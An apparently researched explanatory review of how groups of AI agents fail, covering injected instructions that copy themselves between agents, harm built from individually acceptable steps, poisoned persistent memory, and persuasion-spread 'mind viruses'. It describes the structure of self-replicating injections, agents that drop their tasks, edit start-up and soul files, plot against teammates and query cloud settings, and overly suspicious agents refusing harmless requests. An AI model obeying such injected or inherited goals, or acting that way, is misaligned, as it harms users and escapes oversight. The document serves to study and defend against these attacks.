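# How groups of AI agents fail: spreading goal hijacks, harm from acceptable steps, and poisoned memory

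## What a system of agents is, and three ways it can fail

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools and acts towards a goal someone has given it. The tools might be a web browser, a mailbox, a programming environment or a payment system. When several agents exchange messages, or change the same files, memory or environment, they form a multi-agent system. Firms build such systems to divide up work, much as they do with departments. One agent can search while another writes, each with only the tools and information its job needs.

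Splitting work among agents also creates new ways for it to go wrong. An attacker can plant an instruction in something one agent reads, and that agent can pass it to another as an ordinary piece of work. Several agents can each stay within their own limits but together break a limit that none of them was checking. A false note saved to memory can affect what an agent does a month later, when the message that led to the note is gone.

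### The loop and the context

A language model takes a stretch of text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A program around the model, called the harness, turns that output into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness assembles a text and sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole lengthened text back. This repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool request, and one job can take hundreds of rounds.

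A model's context is the text it is given at each step. In Codex, the context starts with a system message, descriptions of the tools and the developer's instructions. These are followed by the rules on which folders the agent may write to, the user's standing instructions, a note of the current folder and, last, the user's request. The standing instructions at the start are called the system prompt. Each later item has a role label that shows how much weight the model should give it. System text ranks above developer text, which ranks above the user's text.

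A context has a maximum length. When a Codex session grows too long, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter version. Anything the shorter version leaves out is unavailable in later steps, and this can include the fact that a sentence came from a stranger's web page.

### Why data can act as instructions

Tool output goes into the same text as everything else. A web page that the agent fetches, or an email it opens, sits a few lines below the user's request, and the model continues from all of it together. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this by telling the database engine in advance which part of a query is data,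 so that the engine never executes that part. A language model has no such separation between data and instructions. David C writes that there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour real instructions over text that resembles them, and they can mark off outside content, but these measures only make failure less likely. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the problem completely. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications.

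Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the problem to the old telephone network, where commands to the switch travelled on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle at the right pitch could pass for a command. A new standard in the 1980s stopped this by moving commands to a separate channel, but language models do not yet have a separate channel for commands.

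Indirect prompt injection exploits this. Someone with no access to an agent hides instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them. In a harmless case that spread online in 2025, Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, added a line to a LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a flan recipe in its message. NDTV reported that a recruiter then sent a message with a job opportunity and a full recipe. Mattis later said that the message was not a parody and that the recruiter had admitted this, according to the Daily Dot. The same trick could do harm if a job applicant hid a request for an interview in a CV.

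David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. In a multi-agent system, the model may in turn delegate tasks to other agents, which then act as its deputies.

### How agents connect, and where memory sits

Coding tools tend to use an arrangement in which an orchestrator splits a job, hands the parts to sub-agents and combines their reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a literature review, in which a lead agent divides up the question and sub-agents research the parts in parallel. Messages pass through the orchestrator, and a sub-agent usually sees little beyond its own part of the task.

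A pipeline has no central agent, and each agent's output is the next agent's input, so the meaning can shift at every hop (one transfer from an agent to the next). Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) ran such a pipeline with ten different models in *EAIR*, a set of simulated office workflows. In one run, a finance manager said in a meeting that they were inclined to support an 18 per cent discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. Without any attack, a summary dropped the caveat, the customer database then showed the request as reviewed, and the final email presented the discount to the customer as approved. Across 150 runs, 38 final emails misstated the discount's status in similar ways, though later steps caught more errors than they let through.

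Agents can also work as peers that all message one another, with none in charge. Or they may exchange no messages and interact only through a shared environment, such as a calendar or a code repository, where one agent changes a file and another acts on the change. This loosest arrangement is easy to overlook because nobody designs it. In mid-2026, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues found in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that firms seldom connected agents on purpose outside coding, but that agents working for different people in the same firm could already interact through shared documents. A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can reach which others, directly or indirectly.

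Persistent memory is text that an agent or its harness stores outside the context and reads back in later sessions. It may be a private notebook for one agent or a database that a whole group uses. Some of it does not look like memory. Codex, for instance, gathers the user's standing instructions from several sources, and any instruction file that an agent can edit and a later session loads works as memory, as does an ordinary shared folder. It matters who can write to each of these places and who reads from them. A false entry in a private notebook reaches later sessions of the same agent, while one in a shared store reaches everyone who looks there.

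### Three failures in one office

An office might use three agents. The mail agent reads incoming messages and writes up the requests it finds. The planning agent turns requests into tasks and assigns them. The payments agent pays out money up to a fixed limit per payment and cannot see the mailbox. All three can read and edit the same file of notes on suppliers.

A *cascading goal hijack* is a change to one agent's objective that reaches other agents as instructions that seem legitimate. Suppose an outsider's email contains a hidden instruction to pay a bill that does not exist. The mail agent lists the bill among the day's requests, the planning agent turns it into a task, and the payments agent receives a work order from the same source as all its other work orders. Unless the system records provenance (where each piece of text came from and who wrote it), the payments agent's context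 may contain no sign that an outsider was involved.

An *emergent harmful sequence* is a series of actions that are each acceptable alone but together cause harm. For example, a customer writes three times about one late delivery. The mail agent logs three complaints, the planning agent opens a refund task for each, and the payments agent pays all three. Each refund is under the payments agent's limit, but the total is well above what the firm allows any one customer.

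*Memory poisoning* means getting false or malicious content into persistent memory, so that it shapes later behaviour. For example, the mail agent receives an email with false bank details for a supplier and saves them in the supplier file. Weeks later, after the email has been deleted, the payments agent reads the file and pays a genuine invoice into the wrong account.

Ma and colleagues ran a case close to the refund example. Five service roles dealt in turn with the same customer. Each could pay compensation up to a local limit, a finance role reviewed anything larger, and the customer's total was to stay under a shared cap of $40. The total broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, including at least one run with each of the ten models. If *n* agents each make at most one payment of up to *L*, the total can reach *nL*, so the local limits guarantee a cap *C* only when *nL* ≤ *C*. With five roles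 and a $40 cap, any local limit above $8 allows a breach, and the possible total is higher still if roles can pay more than once.

But the agents in that experiment could look up what the customer had already received. Under stronger pressure to perform, they looked less often and paid more. A payment can be within the payer's authority and still be careless, so saying that each step was acceptable doesn't mean that nobody could have known about the problem.

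The three failures can also combine. A note in memory can carry a hijacked goal, and an attacker can deliberately arrange acceptable steps into a harmful sequence. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a hacking group that had Anthropic's model Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which Claude sub-agents then carried out.

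### Would it happen alone?

Many failures in a group of agents would also have occurred if the agent involved had run alone. To tell which ones, an investigator can remove the other agents, rerun that agent with the same model, system prompt, tools and outside text, and see whether the failure recurs.

In the office, the mail agent would still follow the hidden instruction if it worked alone, and would add a bogus bill to its list. But it cannot pay anyone, so losing money this way takes several agents.

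That answer depends on what "alone" means. Another version of the test merges the three roles into a single agent that both reads the mail and holds the payment tool. The bogus bill might well go through then, with no other agent present. When the two versions disagree like this, the danger comes from combining two powers, reading strangers' mail and spending money. Dividing those powers among agents did not remove the danger, because the agents pass work along without passing along where it came from. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) similarly distinguishes behaviour that arises when one agent interacts with its tools and memory from behaviour that arises when agents interact with each other.

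Poisoned memory can do its damage with only one agent, if that agent has the mailbox, the supplier file and the payment tool. More agents make the failure worse, because more of them read the file with the false bank details, and the one that pays never saw the email that might have looked odd. The refund failure, by contrast, depends more on the work being divided. A single agent handling everything in one long session would have the earlier refunds in its context when the third complaint came in. It might still pay, but it would know about those refunds, while in a group of agents it's possible that none would.

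Some failures require several agents, while others can occur in a single agent but get worse with several. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts among multi-agent risks those that are "entirely absent when agents operate individually". *HARP* (2026) introduces a limited disturbance into one agent, a shared context or a memory, and measures how much the local harm grows across the system. Compromising one specialist agent amplified harm most clearly. Corrupting shared context succeeded most often, and failures that persisted over time or in memory had the largest malicious impact. A defender who tracks only how often attacks succeed would therefore underestimate the risk from memory failures.

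Many agents can fail at once without the failure spreading between them. If a hundred copies of one model read the same bad web page, all hundred may go wrong within the hour. This can look like an epidemic, even though each copy would have failed alone. Anderson distinguishes this spread from environment to agent from the spread between agents, and sees signs of correlated failure in the attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The two kinds of spread need different remedies, because cutting the links between agents does nothing about a page they all read.

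*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with groups given identical inputs on consultancy and software tasks. In the groups, one agent made a first proposal and others with different specialisms improved on it. On average, the groups did better on the business goal and worse on ethics. Single agents refused more often, but refusals do not explain the whole gap in ethics, because the work that single agents did hand in was also substantially less harmful. On a task about sepsis in intensive care, for example, the single agents' solutions tended to put more weight on not missing cases than the group's did. The comparison is direct and clear, but it concerns a drift in the quality of decisions rather than any of the three failures in the office.

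Investigators cannot rerun a real incident without the other agents, so they have to work from logs. This is hard because causal responsibility is spread over many roles and shared files, as *LLM agents security duality* (2026) notes. Ma and colleagues attribute a failure to an interaction only if it meets four conditions. Roles or records must have met at an identifiable point, such as a handoff or a delegation. That meeting must have introduced, amplified, authorised or preserved the violation. A rule of the organisation must actually be broken at the end. Finally, specific steps in the log must connect these three. A broken spending cap does not meet this standard by itself, since one reckless agent can also break a cap.

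### Safe agents and safe collections

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general claim that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection. In other words, safety is not a compositional property, which is one that a group is sure to have whenever each of its members has it. Writing only in English is compositional, because if every agent does it, the group does too. Staying under a shared cap is not, because agents that each stay under the cap can still exceed it together.

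*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) uses a deliberately small example to prove that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. The example has three capabilities, *a*, *b* and a forbidden one, *f*, and one rule: whoever has both *a* and *b* can reach *f*. Suppose *a* is reading the payroll file, *b* is sending mail outside the firm, and *f* is leaking salaries. An agent with only *a* cannot reach *f*, and neither can an agent with only *b*, but the two together can. This happens because the rule requires two capabilities at once. If every capability followed from just one other, one of the agents could already reach alone anything the pair could reach, and checking the agents one by one would be enough.

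The proof shows that such a group can exist. It doesn't show how often real agents hold the two halves of such a rule, or how readily they put them together. Answering either question requires evidence from experiments or incidents.

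## Injected instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

A goal hijack spreads most directly when the planted instruction includes an order to repeat it. An agent that obeys writes the instruction into its own output, and the next agent to read that output gets the same order. Lee and Tiwari (2024) made the early measurements of this in *Prompt Infection*, using systems where several agents work on one task. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so their success rates are out of date, but related attacks still work on models from 2026.

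*LLM Prompt Injection Worm* describes the precursor, Morris II, an email worm that researchers demonstrated in early 2024. A poisoned email entered the database of one person's email assistant, the assistant copied the text into a reply, and the reply entered the next person's database. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a later controlled test over 20 hops, in which the injected instructions still both copied themselves and caused the harmful action almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64 per cent of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

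### How the text reaches agents that never read outside content

In the office with mail, planning and payments agents, suppose a stranger's email tells the mail agent to drop its job, do something else and include the whole message in its answer. If the mail agent obeys, its answer to the planning agent contains the stranger's text. The planning agent cannot open emails, but it reads the mail agent's answer, so it receives the same instructions and may pass them to the payments agent. In the bogus bill example, the agents passed on only a changed task, whereas here each agent that obeys passes on the instruction itself.

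Lee and Tiwari's texts had four parts: a command cancelling the agent's original instructions, tasks that depended on each agent's role and tools, a running note where agents added what they had gathered, and an order to copy the text. Together, these parts let an attacker combine the abilities of different agents. To steal data, one agent had to read the poisoned document, a second had to fetch records from a database, and a third had to write code that sent the records out.

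Lee and Tiwari call the system-wide effect a "recursive collapse". In a healthy pipeline of *n* agents, each agent *i* does its own job *f*ᵢ, and a request *x* comes out as *f*ₙ(…*f*₂(*f*₁(*x*))…). In a fully infected pipeline, each agent in turn carries out the same injected procedure instead of the job the developer gave it, and only the running note changes between them, though the system still looks like a division of labour.

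When the attack delivers a scam, false content or a malicious link, the last agent leaves the injected instruction out of its answer, so the user sees an ordinary-looking answer that contains the harmful content. The instruction remains in the messages between the agents, where a monitor could find it, but a monitor that reads only the final answer would miss it.

### Why the receiving agent complies

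The planning agent's job is to act on what the mail agent reports. As with the bogus bill, a report may not show which words came from a stranger. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in hierarchies, where sub-agents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently. An attacker doesn't need access to the channels between agents, because the first compromised agent passes the injected instructions on.

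Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether 18 models would run a command to install malicious software. Seventeen ran it at least once when it came directly from a user, and fifteen did when it was hidden in a document they retrieved. All eighteen ran it when another agent passed it on, including those that had refused it from the other sources.

This is suggestive, but the test was harsh. A model counted as vulnerable if it ran the software even once in up to 18 attempts, so the totals don't show how often each model ran it. Also, the receiving agent's only job was to execute the other agent's instructions, so it may have complied as much because of that role as because of any special trust in fellow agents.

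In a newer study from Tencent's security laboratory, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 tasks in which a harmful action was available, and presented the same harmful aim in two ways. One was a direct malicious request. The other was the history of a job already under way, which ended with the harmful action ready to run, followed only by a message telling the model to continue. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out the action in 40 per cent of cases when asked directly and in 85 per cent when it inherited the work. GLM-5.3 went from 20 to 55 per cent, and its smaller Flash version from 10 to 40. Qwen3.8-27B obeyed direct requests so often (90 per cent) that there was little room for an increase. On ordinary tasks, none of the four did harm in more than 5 per cent of cases.

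So a model's refusal of a direct request doesn't reliably predict what it will do when the same goal looks like work already in progress. The numbers are rough, since each model did each task only once per condition. The history also appeared as the agent's own earlier steps, which differs somewhat from a message sent by another agent, and nothing in the experiment copied itself to other agents.

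Wu and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. A model may treat inherited work as already approved, or simply tend to finish what is half done. Accurate observations earlier in the history may make the bad step that follows seem credible. A complete tool request may also influence the model more than the same idea in prose. A follow-up test gives some support to this last explanation. When GLM-5.3-Flash received only part of the history, it did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the cut left a complete tool request, and in none of the 38 where the history broke off in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text. The tests cannot fully separate the explanations, and more than one may be right.

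### What Lee and Tiwari measured

Lee and Tiwari simulated applications as pipelines in which the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents had roles such as strategist, summariser, editor and writer. They wrote 120 user requests and paired them with poisoned documents, which gave 360 combinations for scams, false content and malicious links. These attacks counted as successful if the last agent produced the harmful output and kept the instruction hidden. Data theft counted as successful only if all three of the necessary agents carried out their tasks.

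For comparison, the researchers used an ordinary injection that told the first agent to pass a command to the second but contained no instruction to keep copying. They tested both injections with global messaging, where every agent saw the full message history, and with local messaging, where each agent saw only part of it.

Under global messaging, the self-copying version usually did better than the ordinary one at scams, false content and malicious links. Its success rate was about 14 per cent higher with GPT-4o and roughly three times as high with GPT-3.5 Turbo. For data theft, the self-copying version did better with three agents, but the ordinary one did better in longer pipelines, by an average of about 8 per cent. Lee and Tiwari think this is probably because agents had to reproduce a long text on top of an already complicated job.

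Local messaging, which restricts what each agent sees, cut the self-copying injection's success by about a fifth, because a single agent that failed to pass the text on broke the chain. It reduced the ordinary injection's success far more, since that version rarely got past two agents.

Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet Lee and Tiwari also say that GPT-4o was better at recognising them. They base this on why attacks failed. Failed attacks on GPT-4o were mostly cases in which the model ignored the injected instruction (66 per cent of failures for the self-copying version, against 9 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo). GPT-3.5 Turbo more often garbled the copy, did nothing or made an error, so much of its protection came from carrying out instructions poorly. But a breakdown of failures doesn't show what share of all attacks GPT-4o recognised, so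 the experiment better supports their other conclusion, that a capable model does more damage once an attacker controls it.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated small towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. They infected one agent in each town by overriding its instructions. The infection spread quickly at first, then slowed as infected agents increasingly met others that were already infected, following the S-shaped curve of logistic growth. The whole town was infected after an average of 4.7 turns with 10 agents and 6.3 with 20. With 50 agents it took about 10.7 turns, assuming the paper's percentage for that town is a share of the population, as it is for the smaller towns.

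The researchers take this to mean that infection becomes more efficient in larger groups, because the number of turns grows more slowly than the number of agents. Simple doubling is enough to explain this slower growth. If each infected agent talks to one other agent per turn, the number infected can at most double each turn, reaching no more than 2ᵗ after *t* turns. Infecting all ten agents therefore takes at least four turns, and infecting all fifty takes at least six. The larger town was further from its minimum than the smaller one.

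The outbreak also depended on memory. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model had rated them. That model gave the infectious text a score of about 2 out of 10, so agents soon stopped recalling it and the infection died out after three turns. The infection took over the town only in a version where the text also manipulated the rating. A memory filter that uses a language model to read untrusted text can be manipulated by an injection.

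### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun Lee and Tiwari's pipelines or town on 2026 models, but related tests with different designs together leave little doubt that self-copying instructions still work.

OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that it had found self-copying injections against its own models. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI found them in June while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, an automated system that looks for new injections. In one case, an assistant built on GPT-5.4-mini passed the injection on in its reply to an email. In another, a series of Slack messages drew GPT-5.5 away from its task until it forwarded the injected message. OpenAI had made repetition in an outgoing channel one of the attacker's goals, so these attacks did not arise by chance. The company saw no effects outside simulated tool calls and plans to train future models against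 self-copying. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) adds that outside commentators also want firms to limit which agents can write and send things.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked five models in a test network running OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for personal agents. An attack counted as successful if the instruction was saved in the agent's settings, ran after a restart and reached other agents. Attacks succeeded in 40 per cent of trials with the most resistant model, Kimi-K2.5, and in 84 per cent with the least resistant, Minimax-M2.5.

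They also followed chains of up to five hops. When each agent had to write the instruction out again, the wording grew vaguer and less commanding, and about 74 per cent of attempted hops succeeded. When agents passed on an infected add-on package instead, the text stayed intact and 96 per cent succeeded. If every hop has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, a chain survives *h* hops with probability *pʰ*, which over five hops is about 22 per cent for rewritten text and 82 per cent for the package. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates an agent's actions from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely, but Zhang and colleagues found that none of the public deployments they examined had switched on the controls that would break the cycle.

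Injected instructions can also spread between agents that never message each other. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the assistants had private memories and no direct contact, but their users exchanged documents. In simulations with 30 agents, an attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of those running GPT-5.6 Luna, with chains of up to eight hops. An outside service helped the attacker by restoring an intact copy of the injected text whenever an infected assistant sent it a document, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the assistants could copy the text unaided.

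This study also complicates Lee and Tiwari's account of model strength. The researchers needed 4,002 development runs to find an attack that spread reliably on GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. Newer models can evidently make an attack much harder to develop, but once the researchers had a working text for Luna, they could reuse it with new goals and in new settings without changing it.

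All these attacks include an explicit instruction to pass something on. Goals can also spread without being copied exactly, as in *Mind Viruses* (2026), which studies ideas that move between agents as they interact.

### Labels and signatures

Lee and Tiwari tried labelling messages so that text would not lose its origin. Their method, LLM Tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of every message. On its own, it lowered the attack success rate by only 5 per cent. This did not surprise them, because ordinary injections also work when the context identifies the text as an email. The tag also names the last sender rather than the original source, so it would tell the payments agent only that a message came from the planning agent, information it already had.

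Tags worked much better when combined with other defences. Marking off text from other agents with special symbols stopped every attack at first, but 76 per cent got through once the researchers adapted the attack, compared with none when they used both tags and symbols. Tags plus an instruction never to alter the user's request let 3 per cent through. These results are encouraging, but Lee and Tiwari wrote the attacks by hand, and they warn that automatically generated ones might get past the tags. They also counted only successful attacks, so their figures don't show whether the defences made the agents worse at their ordinary work.

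A stronger kind of label uses cryptography. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, had each agent sign its messages and attach a record of the task and the agents that had contributed. In a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, this cut the success rate of injections between agents from 31 to 2.8 per cent and added only 3 milliseconds per message. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, which are from roughly the same generation as Lee and Tiwari's models.

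There are reasons to doubt the size of that improvement. The 31 per cent is an average over four kinds of attack, and Paul and Nandy explain how signing stops three of them. The fourth, in which an agent floods another's context with text, succeeded 28 per cent of the time without signing. If signing left that rate unchanged, the average could not fall below 7 per cent even if the other three attacks always failed. Paul and Nandy also report that 4.2 per cent of attacks got past all four of their defences combined, but the rates they give for the separate categories average about 3.2 per cent.

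Signatures also have a more basic problem, which is that they prove only that the mail agent sent a message. If the mail agent has copied a stranger's instruction into its report, the signature is still valid. Wu and colleagues make the same point about authentication in general, since a recognised sender may itself have gone wrong. The record attached to the message could help more if it goes back past the first agent to the outside email, but the receiver still has to use that information. Wu and colleagues propose that the receiver check each consequential action against what the current user has authorised, however settled the plan looks, though they have not tested this.

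### The price of suspicious agents

Developers can also make the agents more wary. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured the drawbacks of doing this. They simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents and sent one of them a malicious message meant to make the group cause an explosion. The agents usually passed on their own new versions of the message, which a filter looking for exact copies would not catch.

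The researchers compared two kinds of defence. Safety instructions in the system prompt told agents to beware of suspicious messages. "Vaccines" were false memories of having received a malicious message and handled it safely, a benign use of the same technique as memory poisoning. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the spread. In a separate test, the researchers sent agents odd but harmless requests and counted how many they accepted. The averages over five OpenAI models were as follows.

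| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Peigné and colleagues describe a potential trade-off in which the safest agents tend to be more suspicious and so less cooperative. Under active safety instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but it accepted only 16.7 per cent of the harmless requests, down from 91.7 per cent. In an office, an agent like that would refuse many genuine requests just because they were unusual. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, active instructions made explosions more common, and the share of runs without one fell from 86.1 to 66.7 per cent.

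The vaccines don't fit this trade-off, because on average they didn't reduce cooperation. The same version of GPT-4o that became so unhelpful under instructions was just as safe with a passive vaccine, and still accepted 91.7 per cent of harmless requests. The vaccines were less dependable on a weaker model. GPT-4o mini avoided the explosion in half of its runs with a passive vaccine, the same proportion as with no defence. The experiment used one laboratory, one harmful goal and 12 malicious messages, and accepting odd requests is only a proxy for working well as a team. It is good evidence that telling agents to be suspicious can make them much less useful, but weaker evidence that security must always do so.

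## Goals that spread by persuasion and survive in files

One agent can persuade a second to adopt a goal by arguing for it in its own words. The second agent can then write the goal down and later argue for it to a third. In *Mind Viruses*, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme tested how far this can go. They call any idea or goal a "mind virus" if it makes the agents that adopt it pass it on. They call the other behaviour it causes, from campaigning for whales to deleting files, its "content".

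An attacker could use a goal that spreads by persuasion, like a self-copying injection, to reach agents that never read outside content, or to redirect a whole project by changing the goals of many agents. Most systems today offer easier ways to do this. The researchers point out that agents working together on code usually share a machine, so an attacker who controls one agent already has access to that machine and has little need to change the others' goals.

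### A team of coding agents

In the first experiment, six agents took jobs from a common queue for a software project, and each ran for 30 turns. One agent started with the mind virus in its system prompt and could only send direct messages, so the idea at first had to spread through those messages. The other five could also edit shared files, run commands and keep private notes.

The researchers compared two topologies. In one, the seeded agent could message all five teammates. In the other, it could message only one teammate, which had to pass the idea on for it to reach the remaining four.

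At the end, each of the other agents got a warning that its context was about to disappear and one more turn to write down what mattered to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded these final notes from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. When the idea was concern for whales, for example, an agent scored 1 for retelling what it had heard and 3 only if it added arguments, plans or tools of its own. This is a strict test of whether an agent took up the idea, but it can miss an agent that acts on an idea without writing it down.

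Two of the ideas, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, were fairly benign. The harmful ones were AI supremacy over humans and world dominance by a single country, which the researchers tested with China, the United States and Germany. AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 32B and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. AI welfare spread with all of these models except DeepSeek V3.2, which didn't write the idea to memory. The researchers attributed this mainly to a lack of ability.

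Infection was much rarer when the seeded agent had only one contact, because the idea usually failed to spread from that contact to the next agent. Some of that drop may come from the choice of seeds. The researchers had picked the seeds that did best in the fully connected team, where a seed never needed a converted agent to convert anyone else.

Infected agents changed what they worked on. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, they took on a project to decode whale calls, wrote code for it and planned to contact marine biologists, but couldn't because they had no email. In a run with Gemini 3 Flash, agents that had adopted AI supremacy dropped their assigned tasks, wrote manifestos and edited a start-up file so the message would keep reappearing. They also sent a request to the service that holds the settings of the cloud machine they ran on.

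That last step was the most serious thing any of the agents did, and it happened in 1 of 20 trials. Edits to start-up files, scripts for spreading the message, and plots to isolate or "purge" teammates that had not converted were much more common. Some of this plotting took place between two agents that had both started out clean. None of this caused real damage, but the agents had little time and few tools to do harm. Twenty trials are also too few to establish the rate of a rare event, since one case in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 25 per cent.

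### Meetings between agents that forget

In the coding team, the seeded agent did much of the spreading itself and could keep repeating its message. An idea moving across the internet would have to spread without such an agent, so the researchers built a second setting they call the virus chain. Agents meet in pairs for ten turns each, and then the harness wipes their contexts. Each agent has its own computer and can keep only what is in a file there.

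Every agent starts with an empty notes file and a file called SOUL.md, which holds its personality and main instructions. The agent can edit SOUL.md, and the harness inserts the file into the system prompt each time the agent wakes. The researchers took this design from OpenClaw, the program for personal agents that was also the target in the *AgentWorm* tests.

The first agent carries the mind virus in its soul file and meets a fixed number of clean agents in separate runs. A judge model checks whether each clean agent's files now hold the idea and are likely to make the agent pass it on when it next runs. Only the infected agents go on to the next round, where they split the same total number of meetings. The proportion infected in each round estimates how contagious the idea still is after that many hops.

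Ideologies also spread in this setting, though the researchers had to search for new seeds that could survive in files. Harmful ideologies spread through chains of Gemini 3 Flash agents but never with Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers also tested mind viruses that each carried an instruction to take a single action. Four of these actions were saving a text file that promotes a cryptocurrency, secretly changing a programming tool so that it marks every file the user commits, deleting files from the user's home directory, and installing a program from an unknown source. These four viruses spread with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their infection rate fell slightly at the second hop and then held roughly steady. A fifth virus, meant to steal secrets, failed completely with Haiku and had some success with Gemini. Agents could also pass on an action without carrying it out exactly,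 and some of those told to install the program read the installation script first.

Haiku rejected every harmful ideology but went along with deleting files, probably because the ideologies were openly harmful, while the seeds for the actions presented them as useful. A model that decides what to refuse from an aim's stated purpose will miss a harmful act that is given a respectable purpose.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune even when the researchers made it the first carrier. It read the mind virus in its own soul file, refused to act on it, deleted it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its soul file was blank. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, but it was about as susceptible to the action seeds as the smaller Haiku, so more capable models are not reliably more resistant.

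The researchers developed the seeds on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, which could make other models look safer than they are. This doesn't explain Sonnet's result, because seeds developed specifically against Sonnet also failed. Most of these models are no longer current (GPT-5.6 has followed GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's V4 has followed V3.2), so the ranking matters less now than the size of the differences between models of the same period.

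### The file that is always there

After a context wipe, an agent no longer remembers the conversation that infected it. If the idea is in its soul file, the agent starts with it in the system prompt, among its standing instructions. If the idea is in another file, the agent has to open that file and then treat the idea as something to act on. The researchers broke down the attempts to spread the action seeds by where the carrier kept them.

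| Carrier | Share of later carriers | Passed it on | Failed because of the carrier | Failed because of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, seeded by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Infected through the soul file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Infected through other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Carriers infected through the soul file passed the content on in 55 per cent of attempts, and those infected through other files in 17 per cent. Most of the gap comes from carriers that never brought the subject up. In meetings where the carrier raised it, the other agent took up the content about 71 per cent of the time in the soul-file group and 55 per cent in the other-files group.

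The agents chose where to save the text, so the table can't show that location alone caused the difference in rates. An agent that kept the text out of its soul file may have been less convinced from the start, and moving it into that file might not have raised the agent's rate to 55 per cent. Still, the explanation fits the results, and the researchers conclude that agents are much more susceptible when they can edit a file that goes into their own system prompt.

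### How many meetings it takes

If each carrier meets *m* clean agents and infects each with probability *p*, it produces *mp* new carriers on average. The number of carriers grows from one generation to the next if *mp* is greater than 1, or equivalently, if *m* is greater than 1/*p*. With *p* = 0.5, a carrier that meets two clean agents only replaces itself on average, so carriers must meet more than two for their number to grow.

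Carriers infected through the soul file have a success rate of 0.55 per meeting, which puts the threshold at 1/0.55, or about 1.8, so two meetings each are enough for the number of carriers to grow. For those infected through other files, the rate is 0.17 and the threshold is about 5.9, so it takes six. With the two groups combined in the proportions in which they occurred, the success rate is about 50 per cent and the threshold is almost exactly two, so the goal could spread even among agents that meet few others.

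Above the threshold, a goal can still die out by chance. If every carrier meets three clean agents and *p* is 0.5, each carrier infects 1.5 others on average. But the first carrier has a one in eight chance of infecting none of its three, and later carriers can fail too, so a goal that starts with one carrier dies out about 24 per cent of the time. Growth also slows once most agents are infected, as it did in Lee and Tiwari's simulated towns.

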